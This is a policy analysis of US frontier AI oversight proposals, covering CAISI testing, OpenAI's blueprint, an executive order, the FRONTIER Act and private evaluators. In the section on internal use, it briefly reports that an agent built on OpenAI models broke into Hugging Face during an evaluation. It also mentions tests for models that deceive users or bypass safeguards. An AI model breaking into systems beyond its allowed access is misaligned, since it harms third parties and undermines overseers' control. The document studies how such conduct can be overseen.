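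The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it would suggest safety improvements. Neither company received a legal concession, but the timing suited OpenAI. The institute announced the agreements on 29 August, a day after the California Assembly passed SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed in a letter on 21 August. Altman welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important that such testing happen at the national level.

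In its March 2025 submission to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, perhaps through a remade AI Safety Institute. Companies would share access and knowledge, and in exchange the federal government would relieve them of state AI rules. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year. It also wanted AI companies to have a single point of entry to the government. Three months after the submission, Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, which, as Hatheway notes, describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. This was close to what OpenAI had asked for, although the administration had its own reasons for the change and OpenAI did not get relief from state law.

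### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) goes much further than the 2025 submission by proposing compulsory testing. OpenAI wants to introduce this in stages. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. The centre's director would report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI could hire quickly at competitive salaries, take on AI researchers for temporary "tours of duty", and use classified computing facilities.

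Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The law would set a deadline for each test. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, equipment or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law would also define which later versions need a new test, so that a company could improve a model without waiting for a test each time.

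OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. This would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate. But as written, the proposal requires only that a model be evaluated, so an agency could apparently buy one that did badly.

In return, OpenAI again wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. It now offered much more than in 2025, including mandatory tests, yearly outside audits and liability without blanket exemptions. California and New York had since passed frontier AI laws, so some of these duties were coming anyway.

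OpenAI's request for a well-funded CAISI is stronger evidence that it wants meaningful tests than it was when all tests were voluntary, because under the blueprint a stronger centre would find more problems and OpenAI would have to publish them. A company that wanted the test to be a formality would benefit from a weak centre, because it could release models untested when the centre's staff missed the deadline.

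### When a test goes badly

If CAISI found that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen and recommended stronger safeguards, the blueprint would let the company add them all, add some, or release the model unchanged and publish its reasons. When the blueprint came out, the journalist Shakeel Hashim said it was unclear what should happen if a test suggests a model is too dangerous to deploy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in the newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

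The blueprint does not define a bad result. Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision markup also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. It is also unclear whether a company that ignored CAISI would be breaking the law. OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that breach their "safety obligations". If following CAISI's recommendations is one of those obligations, the centre has something close to a veto; otherwise, its recommendations are only advice.

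A published warning might still matter in court, because a company that released a model against CAISI's advice would struggle to argue that it had been careful. But Khan notes that the blueprint sets no standard of care and leaves open whether compliance would protect a company from liability or only count as evidence in its favour.

Companies might also be legally unable to publish the most alarming findings, because tests for biological and nuclear risks would draw on classified information.

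OpenAI has since argued, in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that CAISI can move safety policy towards "preventing harm before it occurs". Under OpenAI's own blueprint, that would depend on the company acting on the warning. Khan thinks the design is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because liability can't undo a catastrophe and disclosure doesn't stop a release. Mowshowitz is less worried about the missing veto because he expects that if a test went badly enough, the security agencies would act with or without specific authority and the major companies would cooperate. He is probably right about a dramatic result, but a more typical result might be that a model helps somewhat, in some trials, and that a skilled user can sometimes get round its safeguards. Officials would then have no obvious emergency to respond to, and the company would have a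 commercial reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

The deadline can also let a company release a model before CAISI finishes testing it. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each test takes a team 30 days, and the law allows 45. If three companies submit models on the same day, two tests finish on day 30. The third starts then and would finish on day 60, but the company can release its model on day 45. These numbers are invented, but rival companies often release models within weeks of one another. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension, and in this example 15 days would be enough. OpenAI's concern is also reasonable, because without any deadline an understaffed office could keep a product off the market by doing nothing.

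### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the date on OpenAI's blueprint. Like the blueprint, the order provides for testing without a veto, but the two differ on where the tests happen, what they cover and whether companies must take part. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency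 run the process and need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.

The companies had some influence on the length of the review. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May that several companies planned to send executives to. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported.

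### CAISI in the House bills

Two days after the order, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act. It would establish CAISI in law within the Commerce Department, under a director appointed by the secretary. The centre would write voluntary guidelines and standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to CAISI, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. But nothing in the summary requires developers to submit models to CAISI for testing, so on this point the legislators asked for less than OpenAI had offered two days earlier.

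The White House may be part of the reason. Less than three months before the draft, it released a policy framework telling Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A centre that already exists and issues voluntary guidelines fits that instruction.

The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress allowed it for 2026. The centre could also charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it would license. Khan thinks the main constraint is the supply of specialists and classified facilities, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one.

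An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress still has to appropriate the money each year. The ceiling is also in doubt, because on 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a narrower Obernolte bill that would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

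### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that its controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and assign a board committee to oversee all this.

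The government has no part in these checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no agreed testing method, and that the companies will meet to set standards themselves. This is closest to published standards with no testing, except that the companies write the standards. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A new interagency Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline falls around the start of February 2027, when Democrats will control Congress.

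Some members of Congress want a stronger federal role. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA reviews compulsory. Companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would give the NSA something close to a veto. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline, which is the default that OpenAI asked for.

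| Design | Who tests | Must companies take part? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's current agreements | CAISI | No | The company decides |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Yes, for the most capable models | The company decides, and publishes the findings and its response |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | No | Not specified |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | No duty to submit a model | Not specified |
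| White House accord | The company and an auditor it hires | No | A board committee makes sure the company fixes the problem |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | The company generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations |

### Can testing turn into a hidden permit?

The companies don't want the tester to have a veto mainly because they want to avoid a licensing system. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, thinks the risk of creating one also depends on how secret the testing is. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's post, he argued that a civilian agency testing models in mostly unclassified ways would not become a licensing system, but warned that the classified process in Trump's order might become one in practice.

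This could happen without any change to the order. A company that can't see the NSA's benchmark may not know how to satisfy it. Officials who have the model a month early can ask for changes or more time. The company may want government contracts, and it knows that the government has other ways to hurt it, such as the export controls that Anthropic blamed for the suspension of two of its models in June. So it waits for informal approval. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form", and Mowshowitz thinks it is not all that voluntary.

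A company in this position might be better off with a formal licence. It could appeal a refusal under a licensing law, whereas the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, but officials can still make requests that a company is afraid to refuse.

OpenAI's design would reduce this danger, since published findings make it harder for officials to invent objections and a deadline limits how long they can stall. However, moving the tests from the NSA to the Commerce Department doesn't remove the government's leverage, because Commerce administers most export controls. Although CAISI itself could not block a model, its director would report to a secretary who could treat a bad test result as grounds for restricting one.

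### What advice can achieve

The mistakes an office makes while it learns do less harm if it can't block models. If CAISI had to approve every frontier model now, with its small budget and frequent changes of director, it would probably delay some safe products and approve some dangerous ones. If it only gives advice, a wrong finding causes a company some embarrassment. The company also has no government approval to cite in its defense after an accident, and its engineers may talk more openly to officials who can't punish them.

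The National Transportation Safety Board is an encouraging example of a body that can only advise, since it reports that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations. But airlines know that the Federal Aviation Administration can turn the board's recommendations about aircraft into binding orders, and no agency has clear authority to do the same with CAISI's advice. The board also usually makes its recommendations after a crash, when they are hard to ignore, whereas CAISI would be warning about disasters that haven't happened.

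Publishing test results works best when the danger falls on the buyer. People read crash-test ratings because they will be riding in the car, but a business that uses a model to write software has little reason to switch just because the model could also help a stranger make a pathogen. So a published warning about the worst risks might lose the developer few sales, while a delay to fix the problem could lose it customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Without a veto, or at least a rule that binds all developers, it is up to each company to resist the temptation to skip the delay.

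### Dependence on the companies

Under the current voluntary agreements, a company that disliked a finding could give CAISI less time with its next model or withhold it, so the centre has a reason to be tactful. Hatheway argues that review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. A legal duty to submit models would stop companies from threatening to withdraw, which is the best argument for OpenAI's blueprint over the present arrangement.

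CAISI would still depend on the companies for knowledge. OpenAI wants it to work with developers on measuring recursive self-improvement and to use measurements that the developers supply. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. Khan calls this role for developers the most durable point of leverage in the framework, because whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. It is close to the deck-stacking that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described, except that the regulated companies would do it by designing a test, without another vote in Congress. Khan accepts that CAISI needs industry's help, but wants published methods, independent validation and a rule that the final text belongs to CAISI.

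Staffing raises the same problem. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway, so a capable testing centre has to recruit from the companies it tests. OpenAI's "tours of duty" would help, but a researcher who expects to return to a company has a reason not to embarrass it. Khan notes that the blueprint includes no recusal rules or cooling-off periods. The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, which might persuade more of them to stay, though companies could still pay more.

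A mandatory test also covers only models that a company plans to release. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI's blueprint would leave monitoring of internal use to periodic reviews by private, CAISI-certified assessors. Khan questions the need for these assessors, since government staff could directly review the roughly five frontier developers.

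## Private evaluators and an industry-run regulator

Several proposals give private examiners much more of the work than OpenAI's blueprint does. In one version, competing firms sell evaluations under a government licence and developers have to buy them. In another, the industry pays for a single body that tests everyone's models. Officials would spend most of their time checking the examiners, who could be hired at market salaries. But in most of these designs, the company under examination chooses the examiner, pays it, or both.

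### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes the version with competing firms, which the two first published as a preprint in December 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI in 2019 and now helps run Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021 and which would be regulated under their design.

They think current approaches fail in two ways. Legislatures and agencies can't turn a goal such as safety into technical requirements quickly enough. Governments therefore lean on industry bodies to write the standards, but then private people decide how much risk the public should accept in exchange for progress. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make that choice and private firms to work out how to carry it out:

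1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to regulate, and each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It might also build its own tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.
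5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome and sets rules to keep them honest and competing.

Unlike ordinary auditors, who check companies against someone else's rules, these firms would write the rules themselves and compete to write better ones. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to lead firms to invest in monitoring technology that the public sector is unlikely to build. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would suit companies that sell the same model everywhere.

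Regulatory markets work best when the government can count failures. A licensing office can compare two regulators of self-driving cars after a year of accident reports. It can't compare regulators of engineered pandemic risk this way, because all of them would have a perfect record until the first disaster. The government would have to judge their methods instead, which takes technical expertise that the design assumes it lacks. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder cases.

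### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary system in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. If a developer took part, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could no longer sue it for damages under ordinary injury law.

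Ball would certify whole companies instead of individual models, because a model can change almost weekly and a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will later cover small firms' models. A certifier could then look at internal research and security practices as well as products. He also points out that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly with each other, so they need a go-between.

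The reward for joining a voluntary scheme limits how strict the scheme can be. If a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $300 million (an invented figure), it will join only if meeting the standard costs no more than that. The certifiers would also be competing for its business. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a developer that dislikes the standard can go back to ordinary liability.

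In 2024 Anthropic proposed a California law under which a developer could be liable when other people misused its models. Ball's proposal would remove much of that liability in exchange for certification, so victims would be worse off with a careless certifier than with none.

California took up a version of the idea. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 text of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before doing audits that state law requires, and let the public report misconduct. Newsom signed both bills in September 2026. In their original form, the bills required little of developers, since certification was optional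 and the duty to enrol fell on auditors. That alone would make them easier for companies to support than SB 1047.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a single body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokerages. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

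Demis Hassabis's essay puts independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. He told Axios that independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, would hold a majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Industry and government would also have seats. Neither account covers who would appoint or remove members, so it is hard to say how independent the majority would be.

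The body would write the tests, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. At first it would consult the leading developers, but Hassabis wants it to build enough expertise to write the tests on its own and keep them secret, so that developers can't train a model to do well on the questions without making it safer. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model deceives its users or tries to bypass its safeguards.

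The body would also decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks it would update regularly. Developers would start by sharing these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before release in the United States. Start-ups and academics with less capable models would be exempt.

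The second stage is a licence for release, even if Hassabis doesn't call it one. Google opposed a "Department of AI" in 2023, and three years later the head of its AI laboratory proposed a body that could keep a general-purpose model off the market. The essay is personal, so it doesn't show that Google has changed its position, but Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration and other companies' leaders before publishing it.

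He also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger is serious enough. Rival companies that agreed to this among themselves could be breaking competition law, but a statute could make it lawful. A coordinated slowdown might be the only way for a worried company to slow down without losing customers to a less worried one. It would also preserve the leaders' advantage unless the body let newcomers catch up in the meantime, so who can order a slowdown and who can end it are among the most important questions for the body to settle.

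### The Treasury plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Eastland and Cook, who wrote the Bloomberg story, reported that the plan would create an independent regulator answering to the SEC, as FINRA does. They relied on unnamed officials and others familiar with the plan.

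AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. AI companies wanted predictable rules after the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June and OpenAI changed its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the government's request. The story did not say who would sit on the regulator's board, who would fund it or which tests it would run.

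Bringing in the banks might help with the problem Macey described, in which a regulator hears from only one industry. Banks buy AI models and suffer the cyberattacks, so they have good reasons to complain about a lax standard. But they have no special reason to care about pathogens, so the AI companies would meet little resistance from them on that subject.

Under current law, brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and punishes them, but the SEC has to approve its rules, and members can appeal its punishments to the SEC and then to a federal court. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, sued FINRA, and in 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

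A private body that kept AI models off the market could expect the same challenge, so a government agency would need to be able to review its refusals quickly. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organisation, but it has little experience with biological weapons or cyberattacks by AI models. Without its own experts, it would have to defer to the body on technical matters, and the review would be a formality.

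FINRA's funding is also hard to copy. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can threaten its budget. An AI body might depend on six companies. If they paid equal shares, one company's refusal to pay would cost the body about 17 percent of its income. A mandatory fee would solve this, but the first stage of Hassabis's proposal is voluntary.

### What the rivals praised

Altman called the Hassabis plan "a thoughtful proposal", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Elon Musk also praised it, as Eastland and Cook noted, although Altman and Musk are usually bitter rivals. Such praise is easy to give, and it doesn't show whether the proposed body would be a sensible compromise or would suit the leading companies at the expense of their smaller competitors.

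Amodei instead wanted a body like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. According to Axios, he and Hassabis disagreed mainly about who should hold the authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) overstated the agreement among Altman, Amodei and Hassabis when it described them as sharing a rough framework, in which a body would test frontier models before release, set standards and limit access to dangerous ones. OpenAI's blueprint, published six weeks earlier, would not have let the government block any release.

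Neither of the proposed FINRA-style bodies exists. Hassabis hoped to have his running before the end of 2026, but in early December Congress still had not agreed on the core of an AI bill. The accord that the companies signed at the White House in September lets each of them hire its own auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act's auditors

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to turning regulatory markets into federal law. It creates two kinds of outside examiner, and size thresholds based on a company's figures for the previous three years determine which it must hire.

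| Developer | Threshold | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

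The Act's yearly audit would be demanding because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas under California's SB 53 a company can limit its exposure by promising little. The auditor would publish a redacted report, and the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general would get copies. A violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

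Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have a harder job. They would judge whether a developer's safety measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hypothetical model that would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would call that risk unacceptable, especially since the benefits would go mostly to customers and the damage could fall on anyone. The definition also gives companies a reason to favour an IVO that is optimistic about benefits.

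An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. To get a licence, an applicant would have to describe its methods, report its funding sources and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO seriously violated its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the text includes no fixed term or protection from dismissal. A new administration could therefore replace the person who decides which IVOs are licensed, much as happened with the leadership of CAISI.

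If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. An IVO's report could therefore lead directly to a halt, unlike a report from the assessors OpenAI proposed.

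Under one provision, which resembles something Anthropic asked California for in 2024, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. The bill's criteria require the Under Secretary to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, which is strange because the Under Secretary can only exempt developers.

OpenAI backs the Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), but its own blueprint supports only the outside audits and assessments. OpenAI's position has changed a lot since June if it now accepts the emergency orders too, but less if it supports only the auditing sections.

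The Act's future is uncertain. Trahan was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had published an outline but no bill text by 26 November, and that Representative Ted Lieu, a member of the new Democratic leadership, was drafting his own bill on testing and auditing. In the Senate, Cantwell's October principles call for independent audits before release and for developers to give auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

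### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, who work inside the company over a long period, while ordinary testers get a finished model for a few weeks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Microsoft has suggested a similar idea.

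Embedding evaluators in companies could be a big improvement because it covers models used internally, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. An embedded evaluator might have been present while OpenAI prepared the test that led to the break-in.

American bank regulators already keep examiners inside the largest banks. A bank can't dismiss an examiner whose findings it dislikes, because the examiner works for the government. An AI company can dismiss an evaluator it has invited unless a contract or federal law prevents it. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators of very large developers some of this security, since IVOs could demand unredacted records at any time. In both arrangements, someone who spends years among a company's staff learns what they know but may start to share their view of which risks are worth taking.

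The table compares how the designs deal with the standards and the choice of examiner.

| Design | Who writes the standards | Who chooses the examiner | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Private regulators, to meet outcomes set by government | The company | Academic proposal |
| Ball's certification | Competing private bodies | The company, if it takes part | Policy proposal |
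| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Nobody, since there is one body | No law to create it |
| Treasury plan | AI companies and Wall Street firms would help | Nobody, since there is one body | Last reported under White House review |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs, under Commerce Department rules | The company | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Embedded evaluators | Not set by law | The company | Voluntary promises |

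### Who chooses and pays the examiner

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, once led responsible AI work at Meta. She says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed.

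The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire a private auditor each year and send the report to the state pollution board. The board certified the auditors, but the factories chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

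- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent teams went back to some factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors got more money for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particulates, such as soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the most polluting ones made most of the reductions.

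The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. It does show that certification is a weak safeguard when a company chooses and pays its own examiner. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licences and on a ban on financial ties between auditors and developers, but a developer would still choose and pay its auditor. Evidently because of this danger, the Act requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how independent IVOs are from the industry. Congress could also have the Commerce Department assign the IVOs and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to.

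This approach is in some ways harder to apply to AI than to factories. A second team can measure the same chimney and get roughly the same number. It can also rerun a test on an AI model, but competent evaluators may disagree about which test to run or what the result implies, so leniency is harder to prove. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, random assignment might also give a company one who doesn't understand its systems. The government could instead choose at random from those with the right expertise, which would preserve most of the benefit of random assignment.

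### Paying evaluators to be careful

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators. It extends an earlier model of a race between AI companies. A company that skips safety work moves faster and is more likely to win a large prize, but may cause a disaster that destroys its winnings.

For illustration, I assume that skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, and I leave out the cost of safety work.

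In the model, two careful companies each have an even chance of winning the prize. Two careless ones have the same odds and get there 1.5 times as fast, but they keep their winnings only if there is no disaster. The companies do better together by being careful once the chance of disaster is above one in three (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). But a careful company nearly always loses to a careless one, so companies choose caution on their own only when the chance of disaster is above about 78 percent. When the chance is between those two figures, every company takes risks that all of them would be better off avoiding.

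A careful private regulator can change this by catching careless companies and slowing them down, but it is expensive to run. In the model, it loses 1 for each company it oversees before any government payment, while a careless regulator, which never catches anyone, breaks even. Companies can see whether the regulator is careful before they decide how to behave, and in the important cases they behave safely only if it is. The table shows what a regulator earns per company if the government's payment is 2.

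| Government pays 2 | Careful regulator, companies behave safely | Careless regulator, companies take risks |
|---|---|---|
| For every company overseen | 1 | 2 |
| For every unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Unless the regulator misses an unsafe company | 1 | 0 |

A flat payment rewards the careless regulator most. A bounty for catching unsafe companies also fails, because a good regulator deters unsafe behavior and then has nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues instead recommend a rule they call vigilant incentives. They also found that, when the risks are uncertain, a well-run market of private regulators balances safety against needless delay better than direct government regulation.

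The last rule works only if the government detects unsafe companies that a regulator missed. With a payment of 2, it would have to detect at least half of them, or a careless regulator would earn more on average than a careful one. So the government would have to keep monitoring even after handing over the technical work. The FRONTIER Act contains something like a vigilant incentive, since an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

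Some of the model's assumptions favor private regulators. It has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, but perhaps only half a dozen companies build frontier models, so a real evaluator could lose a large share of its income by losing one client. The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose, which leaves out most of the problem in Gujarat, where factories could pick auditors who would report what the factories wanted.

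### Competition and expertise

Supporters of private evaluators reply that a company would find it harder to capture several competing evaluators than one agency. This argument is good if evaluators are assigned at random, because a company would have to win over all of them to be sure of an easy examination. It is weaker if companies choose their own evaluators, because a company then needs to find only one that is lenient. If each of five evaluators independently has a 20 percent chance of being lenient, a company assigned one at random has a 20 percent chance of a lenient examination, while a company that can choose has about a 67 percent chance of finding at least one lenient evaluator. Adding more evaluators raises that chance further, unless the government is quick to revoke licences.

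Their other reply is that the government can't match private pay or knowledge. Hassabis's main argument is similar. As Sebastian Mallaby summarizes it, in a passage Kellerman quotes in *AI*, self-regulation has the best chance of producing a well-funded and technically skilled safety team "without the world having to wait years for it". Hassabis is probably right about speed, since CAISI has had trouble keeping a director, let alone a large staff. But private evaluators would recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI, and those experts would have the same ties to the companies whoever hired them. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer, who wants compulsory NSA reviews, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His objection is strongest for biological and nuclear risks, where the most useful tests draw on classified information.

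Private bodies may also look only for the dangers they are set up to find, and an evaluator paid to test for catastrophic risk has no commercial reason to point out what those tests miss. A September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from competitors. It notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast.

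## A halt that only a judge can order

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic take its two newest models off the market, without a judge's order or a law on AI. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published its own plan for stopping dangerous models. The draft bill that followed from this plan became public in October and would allow a halt only if a federal judge ordered one.

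### The suspension of June 2026

The models were Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, which only selected customers could use. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that it had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

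The letter relied on rules enforced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export, and the requirement applies at once. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

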